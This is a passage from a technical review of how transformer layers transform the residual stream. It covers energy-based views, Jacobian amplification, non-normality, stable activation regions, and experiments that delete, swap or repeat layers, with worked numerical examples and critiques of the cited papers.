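downhill: W_Qᵀ Σ α_j W_K h_j

They are equal if the value matrix equals the key matrix and the output matrix equals the query matrix. Standard training doesn't impose these constraints. A similar condition on the MLP requires its first and last matrices to be transposes of each other.

Xu and colleagues trained models of around a hundred million parameters that meet these conditions. Constraining the attention halved its parameters and made predictions only slightly worse. Models with both halves of each layer constrained and two steps per half performed nearly as well as Llama-style models. Three or more steps brought no consistent gain, which they attribute to the difficulty of training through that many steps. Energy-based layers can therefore model language at this scale, but the result doesn't show that ordinary layers are energy-based.

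### One energy for a whole transformer

Xu and colleagues describe each token as lowering its own energy with the other tokens held fixed. This doesn't prevent cycles when tokens influence one another in both directions. For example, if one token's value a moves to lower ab while another's value b moves to lower −ab, the pair keeps rotating around zero.

The Energy Transformer (Hoover et al., 2023) avoids this by defining one energy over all tokens together. A token affects the energy both when it attends and when others attend to it, and the layer has to account for both. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, note that this requires two softmax passes, so it is a new architecture and not a description of the standard one. *NRGPT* (2025) applies the idea to GPT-style models and replaces the stack of layers with a single repeated module, because all steps of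 descent on one energy must share their weights. The energy still falls only under certain conditions, which depend on the normalisation.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tried to find an energy that would produce something close to an existing transformer. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes their energy as having two parts. The first falls as tokens move closer together and closer to zero, and lowering it gives an attention-like step. Lowering the second gives a matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinear function, in place of the MLP. A step that lowers one part could raise the other, so the proof has to show that the sum still falls. The proof applies to a transformer with symmetric matrices that are the same at every layer. Tomihari and Karakida add that it also puts conditions on the step sizes and on how close the state is to a fixed point.

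In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) treat attention as a gradient step on an energy of interaction between tokens and the MLP as a step on a separate energy for each token, but they allow learned matrices to multiply both gradients. Such a matrix can turn a downhill step sideways or uphill, so the energy need not fall. They therefore don't regard transformers as consistently minimising or maximising a fixed energy, and call optimisation algorithms "design analogies". Quemy found that token paths in Pythia-160M don't move towards denser regions, which rules out one natural candidate for such an energy.

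Zimin and colleagues used the analogy to design a better architecture by adding momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent by carrying part of each step into the next. The loss on web text fell from 2.990 to 2.920 for a model with 124 million parameters, and from 2.758 to 2.702 for one with 354 million. But the momentum versions also had an additional embedding table, with 38.6 million parameters in the smaller model, which may explain part of the gain. Momentum also creates a second stream of information between layers, which could help even if the layers do not perform gradient descent.

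### Stability without an energy

According to Tomihari and Karakida, earlier proofs that self-attention has an energy function usually assume symmetric weights, a single head and continuous time. They relax the first two assumptions, but still need a symmetric value matrix and, when there are several heads, need those heads to act in perpendicular directions. They therefore analyse the Jacobian, which one can compute for any differentiable layer.

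A layer's Jacobian can also show that the layer isn't doing plain gradient descent. The Jacobian of a gradient step is the identity minus η times the matrix of second derivatives of E. That matrix is symmetric, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are real and the step only stretches, shrinks or flips directions. If a layer's Jacobian has complex eigenvalues, nearby states rotate, so the layer isn't simply following a gradient. The layer may still lower some energy, since a state can spiral into a fixed point while an energy falls.

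For a layer that adds attention to the state and then normalises the result, Tomihari and Karakida proved that

‖J‖ ≤ (γ/R)(1 + η‖J_att‖)

Here ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small disturbance, J_att is the Jacobian of attention alone, γ is the largest learned scale in the normalisation, and R is a lower limit on the length of token vectors before normalisation. Longer vectors make the layer less sensitive, because normalisation shrinks them more. Normalisation also reduced the rotation in small trained models that repeat one attention layer, which were not pretrained language models. The best-performing of these models were close to the boundary between settling and instability, where an energy that guarantees settling would describe them poorly.

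### The power method

The power method resembles a layer with normalisation more closely than gradient descent does. It finds the principal eigenvector of a matrix F, the direction that F stretches most, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by F and rescaling it to length 1. If F doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, a vector that starts halfway between them, 45 degrees from the first, moves to 27, 14 and then 7 degrees from it over three steps. With a residual connection, the factors become 3 and 2, and the angles shrink more slowly, to 34, 24 and 17 degrees.

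*Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026) takes F to be the product of a layer's output and value matrices. Attention also mixes tokens, but if the tokens are already alike, their average is nearly the same as each of them, and the layer just applies F. For a model with the same weights at every layer, Li and Altafini proved that tokens which start close enough to the principal eigenvector of F all converge to it. The proof leaves out the MLP and assumes that F is symmetric, that its largest eigenvalue is positive and distinct, and that tokens attend in both directions.

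They then tested pretrained models, again without the MLPs and with a simplified normalisation. In ALBERT, a version of BERT that repeats one layer, the tokens converged as predicted. In some ALBERT variants, the largest eigenvalues were complex, and the tokens kept rotating in a plane instead of converging.

GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BERT have different matrices at every layer, so the target direction changes from layer to layer. Nearly every layer still turned tokens towards its own principal eigenvector on average, but the alignment stayed weak because the largest eigenvalue was only slightly larger than the next. Li and Altafini could produce strong alignment with a direction of their choice by adding a large matrix to the last layer, which made the largest eigenvalue much larger than the next.

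## What happens to a small disturbance in later layers?

If a researcher adds a small vector to a token's state after layer 5 of a 32-layer model, the difference from the undisturbed run may grow, shrink or change direction as it passes through the remaining layers. Calculations with Jacobians, which describe infinitely small disturbances, suggest that trained models amplify some of them strongly. Experiments with larger disturbances often find that the output hardly changes, and both results can be true of the same model.

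### Growth that doesn't last

If a disturbance δ is small enough, a layer simply multiplies it by the layer's Jacobian, and a stack of layers multiplies it by each Jacobian in turn:

δ(l+k) ≈ J_(l+k−1) ··· J_(l+1) J_l δ(l)

The eigenvalues of such a matrix describe only vectors that keep their direction. Its singular values measure stretching whether or not the direction changes, and the largest is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. In a normal matrix, which has perpendicular eigenvectors, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, but in a non-normal matrix they can be very different.

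The matrix J = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]] turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector. But the singular values are about 4.06 and 0.06, so a single multiplication can make a vector about four times longer. The vector (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), then (3, 0.125), because the second coordinate adds to the first before both shrink. After three such layers, a disturbance that started as (0, 1) would still be about three times its original length. Its length would fall to about 0.75 after six layers and 0.08 after ten.

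When the layers differ, a disturbance can grow in the long run even if every layer has small eigenvalues. The transpose of J turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 4x + 0.5y) and has the same eigenvalues as J. If the two alternate, each adds to the coordinate that the other multiplies by 4, and some disturbances grow by a factor of about 16.5 with every pair of layers. A disturbance is guaranteed to shrink at every step only if all the singular values are below 1.

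The finite-time Lyapunov exponent summarises this growth as an average rate per layer. For K layers it is

Λ_K = (1/K) ln σ_max(J_K ··· J_1)

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the product. A positive exponent means that at least one disturbance has grown. If J repeats, the exponent is 1.40 after one layer, 0.70 after two and −0.25 after ten, and it approaches ln 0.5 = −0.69. The usual definition of chaos relies on this limit, which a finite stack of layers never reaches.

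### What "nearly linear" means

The Jacobian predicts the effect of a disturbance only where the layer responds almost linearly. Some papers describe transformers as "nearly linear", but the phrase can refer to a different property.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) finds the single matrix that best maps the states before a layer to the states after it, and scores the fit from 0 to 1. The score was close to 1 in all the decoder models tested. The residual connection can account for much of this, and it also explains most of the high correlation between successive half-layers in Llama. Suppose every update is a fifth as long as the state, at right angles to it and completely unpredictable. A linear rule that predicts no change would miss only 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the new state's squared length. A score based on that error would be 0.96, even though the rule predicts nothing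 about the update.

According to the paper, each block adds little to the stream, so neighbouring states are closely aligned, and a series of seemingly linear blocks can still act nonlinearly. Quemy avoided the alignment problem by using affine fits to predict the step between states instead of the state.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a separate linear map for each input, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method freezes the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalisation and the nonlinear part of each MLP at their values for that input. This leaves one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

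Such a map doesn't predict what happens to a disturbance. For example, x² can be written as x times x. Freezing one factor at 3 gives the linear function 3x, which equals x² at x = 3. If x rises to 3.1, 3x rises by 0.3 but x² rises by 0.61, close to the 0.6 predicted by its derivative of 6. Golden likewise says that the map holds at the chosen input but not near it.

It is also easy to construct a matrix that is exact at one input, because for any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' leading output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and to words related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

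### Do layers amplify the same directions?

A disturbance grows most when each layer stretches it into a direction that the next layer also stretches. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared the Jacobians of different layers in more than 30 language models. They left out the skip connection, so their Jacobians describe only the update. In trained models, the layers tended to share their leading singular vectors, so they responded most to similar directions and produced updates in similar directions. Untrained models showed no such coupling. In two large Pythia models, the coupling grew during training, most clearly between neighbouring layers.

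Across models, the average coupling accounted for 80% of the variance in benchmark scores and correlated with them more strongly than the number of parameters or layers did. But the models came from many organisations and differed in their training data and methods, so better training could have raised both coupling and scores without one causing the other.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested whether the directions in which a layer produces its strongest output are the ones to which the next layer responds most. In Llama 3.1 8B the average overlap was 0.016, the value expected for two unrelated sets of 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The middle layers of OLMo 3 7B were a partial exception, with overlap reaching 0.09 to 0.15 when the skip connection was removed. Layers can be strongly coupled even when this overlap is low. For example, if two layers each respond to a disturbance along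 x by adding one along y, they are perfectly coupled, but the second layer does not respond to what the first has added.

Farid measured how much of the growth accumulates, using training checkpoints of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). Farid treated all 16 tokens of a context as one state, so the measurements include disturbances that attention passes from one token to another. In Pythia-160M, the average exponent of a single layer rose from 0.59 to 2.17 during training, with the growth of the stream itself subtracted. The exponent for the whole stack, without that subtraction, rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 per layer.

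An exponent of 0.58 over 12 layers means that the most amplified disturbance grows about a thousandfold. It would grow by a factor of tens of trillions if the direction each layer stretched most came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretched most. Farid divides the logarithm of the actual growth by the logarithm of this maximum, and the ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.22 during training. Individual layers became more sensitive, but their most sensitive directions lined up less well.

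These exponents measure growth in the most amplified of thousands of directions, so a typical disturbance grows less. The thousandfold figure also refers to absolute length, and a disturbance gains relative influence only if it grows faster than the stream. Farid averaged over only eight prompts and two small models.

### A learned funnel

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians across the full depth of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. These Jacobians come from isolated layers, so the results leave out disturbances that spread between tokens through attention.

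They summarised each product by its effective rank. If σ_i are the singular values and p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j² is each one's share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.38, because the larger one dominates. If a symmetric matrix has those two singular values, applying it twice turns them into 9 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.07. Multiplying matrices can therefore concentrate amplification in fewer directions even without training, so an untrained control is essential.

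In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. For Gemma's whole stack of 42 layers, it was 5.9. The OLMo developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so Fernando and Guitchounts could also test that model with its initial random weights. Its whole stack had an effective rank of about 326 before training and about 42 at the end of pretraining, so in OLMo, at least, training produced most of the funnel.

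To save computation, they kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for the OLMo products. No effective rank calculated this way can exceed 512, so the 436 for Llama's last layer is probably far too low. They used all the singular values for the last layer of the untrained OLMo and got an effective rank of 4,006. The limit matters much less for a product dominated by about seven directions.

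Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of about seven for Llama's whole stack, which measures how much the stack stretches some directions relative to others. If it stretches one disturbance a thousandfold and another tenfold, the second counts for a ten-thousandth as much in the formula, even though it has also grown. The most sensitive directions may also differ from text to text. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive the stack, and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry.

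### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether the funnel comes from the eigenvalues or from non-normality. The Schur decomposition separates the two:

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q changes the coordinates without changing lengths, Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The two-by-two matrix J in the earlier example already has this form, with the two 0.5s in Λ and the 4 in N. Removing N leaves a matrix that halves every vector, so the temporary growth disappears.

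They removed or doubled N at every layer and multiplied the matrices again, which gave these effective ranks for the whole stack:

| Model | N removed | As trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Changing N in the untrained OLMo had almost no effect. Replacing N in the trained models with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The funnel therefore depends on how the entries of N are arranged, not only on how large they are.

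Without the non-normal part N, OLMo's effective rank was close to its untrained value. Llama's effective rank was still only 45, so the eigenvalues may also contribute to its funnel, but there is no untrained Llama for comparison. The calculation used Jacobians averaged over 1,000 texts, and the product of these averages can differ from the product of the Jacobians for any real text. Fernando and Guitchounts changed only the matrices and did not run a model without its non-normal part, so the experiment explains the funnel in these products but can't show that a model needs non-normality to predict text.

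### Is 98% complex eigenvalues a lot?

In every model and layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues of these averaged Jacobians were complex. Since complex eigenvalues indicate rotation, Fernando and Guitchounts take this as evidence that transformers route information through rotations.

A random matrix has about as many complex eigenvalues as the trained one. If the entries of a real d × d matrix are independent Gaussian numbers, the expected number of real eigenvalues is about √(2d/π). For d = 4,096 this is 51, so nearly 99% of the eigenvalues are complex. Adding the identity matrix for the skip connection shifts every eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change this percentage. The number of complex eigenvalues is therefore not evidence that training has produced rotations.

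The size of the rotation would be more informative than the percentage of eigenvalues that are complex. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i turns vectors by about 0.6 degrees per layer and an eigenvalue of i turns them by 90 degrees, but both count as complex. In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues after the first layer lay in a tight cluster around 1, and training spread them out. That change is better evidence of learned structure than the percentage.

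Fernando and Guitchounts also call Llama's early layers "near-pure rotators", but these layers don't preserve lengths as a pure rotation would. They stretched the most stretched direction about a million times more than the least stretched one. The label is based on the small overlap between the directions that these layers amplify most and the directions in which they produce output, which was about 0.04, compared with 0.016 for unrelated directions. Rotations are also normal matrices, so a non-normal layer doesn't necessarily rotate.

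Late layers look more symmetric mainly because the identity matrix from the skip connection makes up a larger share of their Jacobians. The overlap rose to 0.70 by layer 29, but it stayed below about 0.20 at every layer when the skip connection was removed.

### Moving Llama's state

These calculations don't show what happens after a large disturbance. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the state of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components of the model's trajectories, then followed it through the next 12 half-layers. They used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

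Fernando and Guitchounts found that states moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path. They describe this return as self-correction and compare it to an attractor. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far from the original path, and those moved at layer 31 recovered even less. But layer 31 is the last layer, counting from 0, so the model had almost no depth left to correct the change. Fernando and Guitchounts also contradict themselves about where recovery is strongest, giving the middle layers in their results and the lower layers in their discussion.

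It is also unclear what information the state recovered. Moving it to a point in this plane set all its other principal components to their averages, which erased most of its information about the text. Its later position in two dimensions can't show whether that information came back, because updates could return a state to the path most trajectories share without restoring what was lost. Fernando and Guitchounts give no figures for the recovery, and they acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

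### Activation plateaus

Smaller disturbances give clearer evidence of robustness. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 has activation plateaus, which are regions around real activations where small changes barely affect later layers. They also found that moving an activation towards another real one changed the output over a shorter distance than moving it towards a random point with matching statistics, which suggests that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions.

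Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from activation a towards activation b means adding a multiple of b − a, which also removes part of a. They instead added the difference between two other activations. With this correction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random points with matching statistics. Both still changed the output more than completely random directions did.

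Lee and Heimersheim measured the change in output mainly by the KL divergence between next-token predictions. Their curves typically began with a plateau and then rose roughly in a straight line. A flat start is weak evidence by itself, because KL divergence is zero without a disturbance and can't be negative, so it must start flat in any smooth model. The distance between final states is a stricter measure, since in a linear model it rises from the start, in proportion to the disturbance.

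Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used that distance. They took the last token's state after the first layer for two prompts and moved from one state to the other in 50 equal steps, running the remaining layers at each step. They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

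In untrained models, the distance between final states rose almost linearly. In trained models, it stayed low at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. When Janiak and colleagues started from layer 7 of a Qwen2 model instead of layer 1, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

They conclude that activation space contains large stable regions with narrow boundaries between them. Prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", seemed to lie in different regions. For two prompts about a cloud of mist and a cloud of dust, the distance rose almost linearly, which they take to mean that both lie in the same region. A disturbance inside a region therefore still has some effect. They saw similar results in several other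 model families, but not in Gemma.

### How amplification and robustness fit together

A rule with two stable fixed points can damp a disturbance in one place and amplify it in another. Suppose each step turns x into 1.5x − 0.5x³, which leaves 1, −1 and 0 unchanged. A state moved from 1 to 0.8 goes to 0.944 and then 0.995, so the disturbance almost vanishes. States at 0.05 and −0.05 start only half as far apart as 0.8 and 1, but after ten steps they are close to 1 and −1. A transformer uses a different rule at each layer, but it can also damp some disturbances and amplify others.

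The size of a disturbance matters for the same reason. A Jacobian describes the slope at one point and can't show how far away a boundary is. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. A disturbance that covers a small fraction of that distance may stay inside the stable region, while a larger one in the same direction crosses the boundary. According to Farid, earlier work on small image classifiers found that the Lyapunov exponent was largest along ridges that separate the classes. This is consistent with stable regions, although that work did not study transformers.

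How much a disturbance grows depends on its direction, even when the disturbance is infinitely small. Suppose a stack of layers stretches seven of 4,096 directions by the same large factor and shrinks the rest to zero. A random disturbance lies mostly outside those seven directions, so it ends up about √(4096/7) ≈ 24 times smaller than a disturbance of the same initial size aligned with one of them. A model can therefore have a large Lyapunov exponent and still be fairly insensitive to random noise.

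### Are feature directions special?

Many researchers believe that language models use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are only approximately perpendicular. Each active feature then produces a small false signal along the directions of other features. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these false signals while still responding to real features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether models do this.

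They turned an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's state had moved by a set amount, which marks the edge of the plateau. After measuring this angle for two directions separately, they measured it for mixtures of the two. If x and y are the amounts of each direction at the edge, as fractions of the amounts needed when each acts alone, they fitted

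xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the response depends only on the overall size of the disturbance after each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. With p above 2, the model responds more to either pure direction than to a mixture of the two. Superposition requires more features than the stream has dimensions, and a response with p = 2 can't favour that many directions because it depends on a matrix with no more eigenvectors than dimensions.

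In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for 318 pairs of directions that represent known concepts. The gender direction, for example, is the average difference between activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Two other methods of finding candidate features gave medians of 2.16 and 2.19. Random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated activations gave values close to 2.

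Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similar exponents for concept directions in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They also found similar exponents when they changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of distance. As they turned the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure disturbance to leave the plateau. The effect could be larger for the model's true features, since the concept directions may only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

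A linear model could also produce an exponent above 2 for a single pair. If the effects of two directions partly cancel in later layers, a mixture does less than either direction alone. Reversing one direction would turn this cancellation into reinforcement and push the exponent below 2. Whether a gender direction points from male to female or the other way is arbitrary, so cancellation and reinforcement should be about equally common. This makes cancellation an unlikely explanation for a median of 2.3. Testing both signs for each pair would settle the question, but the experiment tested only one.

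Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction. The model could have learned to resist noise, or it could push unusual states back towards the region where real activations lie, without treating particular features differently. When they searched for the directions with the highest exponents in preliminary experiments, many of the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.

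## Do attractors and flows make sense when every layer is different?

Strictly speaking, a standard transformer has no attractors over depth, because it applies a few dozen different rules once each instead of repeating one rule indefinitely. Farid looked for studies that apply any of fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics to the layers of a network, and found none for six of the concepts, including cycles and phase transitions.

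Some concepts from dynamical systems still apply in a modified form. How much they explain depends on how similar the layers are. Researchers have tested this similarity by deleting, swapping, repeating and replacing layers.

### Two layers that pull in different directions

Suppose layer A turns x into 0.5x + 0.5, whose fixed point is 1, and layer B turns x into 0.5x − 0.5, whose fixed point is −1. These are the two layers from the discussion of energy, where a state that started at −1/3 cycled between −1/3 and 1/3. States that start elsewhere approach the same cycle, because A followed by B turns x into 0.25x − 0.25, whose only fixed point is −1/3.

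| Layers applied | Start at 10 | Start at −10 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −2.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.94 | 1.25 |
| 6 | −0.17 | −0.48 | 0.31 |
| 8 | −0.29 | −0.37 | 0.08 |

The fixed points of A and B don't determine where the state ends up, but every layer still halves the distance between the two trajectories. The order of the layers only changes where the trajectories end. After four As and then four Bs, the same two starting points lead to −0.84 and −0.92.

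A fixed point still makes sense when layers differ, provided they share it. For example, the maps 0.5x + 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2 both leave 1 unchanged and move every other value closer to it, so applying them repeatedly in any order leads toward 1. Something similar may happen with massive activations, which are a few entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and almost the same for every text. Farid suggests that they can be read as a near fixed point over depth. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the vectors for the first tokens of documents stop changing direction early. However, a layer's update barely turns a very long vector, so a steady direction doesn't show that the layers would bring a displaced state back.

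### Growth, contraction and moving targets

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how much a stack of layers stretches or shrinks small disturbances, so it applies even when the layers differ and the stack is finite. For A and B, it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per layer, regardless of the order or number of layers.

In general, though, the exponent depends on which layers it covers and on how we measure length. If the residual stream grows tenfold over 32 layers, measuring disturbances relative to the stream's size lowers the exponent by (ln 10)/32, or about 0.07 per layer. That can change whether disturbances count as growing or shrinking, although a one-off factor of ten would not affect the average rate over infinitely many layers.

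If every layer is contracting, any two states get closer together with depth, even when the layers differ. Suppose no layer's Jacobian multiplies the length of any vector by more than c, where c is below 1. Each layer then maps the straight line between two states to a curve at most c times as long, so the new states are at most c times as far apart. After K layers, the distance is at most c^K times the original.

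We can choose how to measure distance, as long as we use the same measure at every layer. The matrix [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]] from the previous section can make a vector about four times longer. But if we multiply the second coordinate by 16 before computing length, the matrix shrinks every vector to at most 0.64 of its length. When the layers alternate between this matrix and its transpose, no single measure makes both matrices shrink every vector, because some disturbances keep growing.

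A transformer that strongly shrank the distances between all states would be useless, because it would make nearly the same prediction for every text. If each of 32 layers halved the distance between the states of two texts, only about one four-billionth of it would remain. Contraction can therefore be strong only in some directions or within limited regions, such as the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found.

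A pullback attractor is a target that moves as the rules change. To find it, we fix the layer at which we observe the state and start further and further back, rather than fixing the start and looking further ahead. If every starting state leads to the same state at the observed layer, that state is the pullback attractor there. In the alternating example, it is −1/3 before each A and 1/3 before each B.

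This definition requires an infinite past, but a transformer begins at its embedding. A finite version would measure how much of an initial difference remains at a given layer. The common path that Sarfati and colleagues found in GPT-2 is one candidate for a target that moves from layer to layer. To test it, researchers would have to push states off the path and see whether they return.

### Adding the layer number to the state

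There is a simple way to turn any stack of different layers into a system with a single rule, which is to include the layer number in the state:

(h, l) → (h + f_l(h), l + 1)

The rule is now the same at every step, so the system is formally autonomous. But the rule is just a list of all the layers, with l selecting which one to apply, and we could write 32 unrelated functions the same way. The new system also has no fixed points or cycles, because l always increases.

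Adding the layer number explains something only if the rule depends on it in a simple way. For example, a single block with a few adjustable numbers per layer would be much shorter to describe than 32 separate layers.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues deleted one transformer layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues either deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changing the last layers did more damage than changing the middle ones. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deletion.

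*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cites work in which Sun and colleagues repeated or reordered the middle layers of a frozen model, and studies that removed many deep layers with little loss of accuracy.

Swapping is a weak test of whether two layers do the same thing. If one layer adds 1 to the first coordinate and the next adds 1 to the second, their order doesn't matter, although they do different jobs. More generally, suppose two neighbouring layers add small updates f and g, whose Jacobians are J_f and J_g. Swapping the layers changes the result by about

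J_g f − J_f g

The first term is the second layer's response to what the first layer has added, and the second term is the first layer's response to what the second has added. Both are small if neither layer uses the other's output. Csordás and colleagues found this kind of independence in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. This independence also fits the view of layers as an ensemble.

Lad and colleagues propose that the computation goes through four stages:

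- early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names
- middle layers build features that represent meaning
- later layers turn these features into candidate next tokens
- the last layers remove irrelevant features and sharpen the prediction

Attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens, and one early head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the first fragments of a word to its last. Evidence for the second stage comes from linear probes trained to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes worked best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed no confident prediction. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. They become rarer in the last layers, where suppression neurons are more common.

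Several of these measures change gradually, so they are stronger evidence that layers at different depths do different things than that stages have sharp boundaries. But if the update rule changed little within a stage, each stage could be studied as a short autonomous system. Showing this would require evidence that layers within a stage can replace one another.

### Repeating layers of a finished model

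Applying a layer a second time directly tests whether the state leaving it is near one of the layer's fixed points. If the state were near one, the second application would hardly change it.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, repeated groups of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, without retraining it. With a loop count of three, they tried every choice of first and last layer on a test that requires working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Every choice lowered accuracy, in some cases almost to chance. In those cases, at least, the repeated layers must have moved the state a long way.

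Repetition does less harm when the steps are shorter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, apply a group of layers g several times but move only part of the way each time:

x(k+1) = (1 − 1/K) x(k) + (1/K) g(x(k))

With K = 2, the state takes two half-steps instead of one full step. In Qwen3-1.7B, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba, repeating the middle four layers this way raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 percentage points. Repeating six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

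Chen and colleagues treat the shorter steps as a more accurate solution of a differential equation that the layers approximate. But the later layers were trained on the result of one full step, so a more accurate solution may not suit them. In a toy network from the same paper, the error was 0.015 without repetition, 0.36 with two half-steps and 2.88 with two full steps.

Half-steps also stay close to the original by design. If the update is the same at the start and halfway along, two half-steps add up to exactly the original update. So the small effect of repeating four layers may mean only that their update varies little between those two points.

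Lys and colleagues also reduced the damage by averaging the repeated states with earlier ones. Repeating layers worked best at about 40% to 60% of the depth. Most gains were below one percentage point and within the margin of error, and the results for Llama 3 8B were mixed. Random noise of the same size generally did worse, so the repeated updates may carry some useful information.

Sukthanker and Cameron repeated layers of Qwen3-8B without retraining it, increasing the number of layer passes from 36 to 45. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder set, but neither gain was statistically significant.

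Training can make a model better at reusing its layers, but *One Model, Two Paths* (Shen, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that training a pretrained model for repeated passes can make its single-pass predictions worse. Models trained with shared layers often repeat only a middle group of layers, which *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes as particularly effective. This is consistent with the special role of the first and last layers.

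### Two or three blocks in place of twelve

The most direct evidence that different layers can share a rule comes from vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed that the layers of these models form a few consecutive phases, each of which can be reproduced by repeating a single block.

They call this the block-recurrent hypothesis. A network satisfies it if a small number k of blocks can reproduce its states at every layer l with an average error of at most ε:

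E‖h(l) − B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1)(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, B_j^(n_j) means block j applied n_j times, and the repetition counts n_j add up to l. The substitute must match the intermediate states as well as the final output.

Jacobs and colleagues looked for phases by measuring the cosine similarity between each token's states at every pair of layers. An algorithm then divided the layers into consecutive groups with high similarity within each group. It divided a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, into two groups of seven and five layers, or three groups of seven, three and two.

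Layers can have similar states but perform different computations. If all updates were equally long and at right angles, the states after l and m updates, with l smaller than m, would have a cosine of √(l/m). The cosine would be 0.71 between the states after one and two updates, but 0.96 between those after 11 and 12. Late layers would look like a phase just because each one changes the state by a smaller proportion.

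Jacobs and colleagues tested for a shared rule by training substitutes called Raptors. Each block first learned to predict the next layer's state from the correct one, and then from its own earlier predictions. The researchers then trained all the blocks together. A three-block version trained only on correct states reached 3.9% accuracy on image classification, because its training had not exposed it to its own errors. Training on its own predictions as well raised accuracy to 72.7%, and further changes raised it to 83.0%.

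| Model | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, three blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, 12 layers | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
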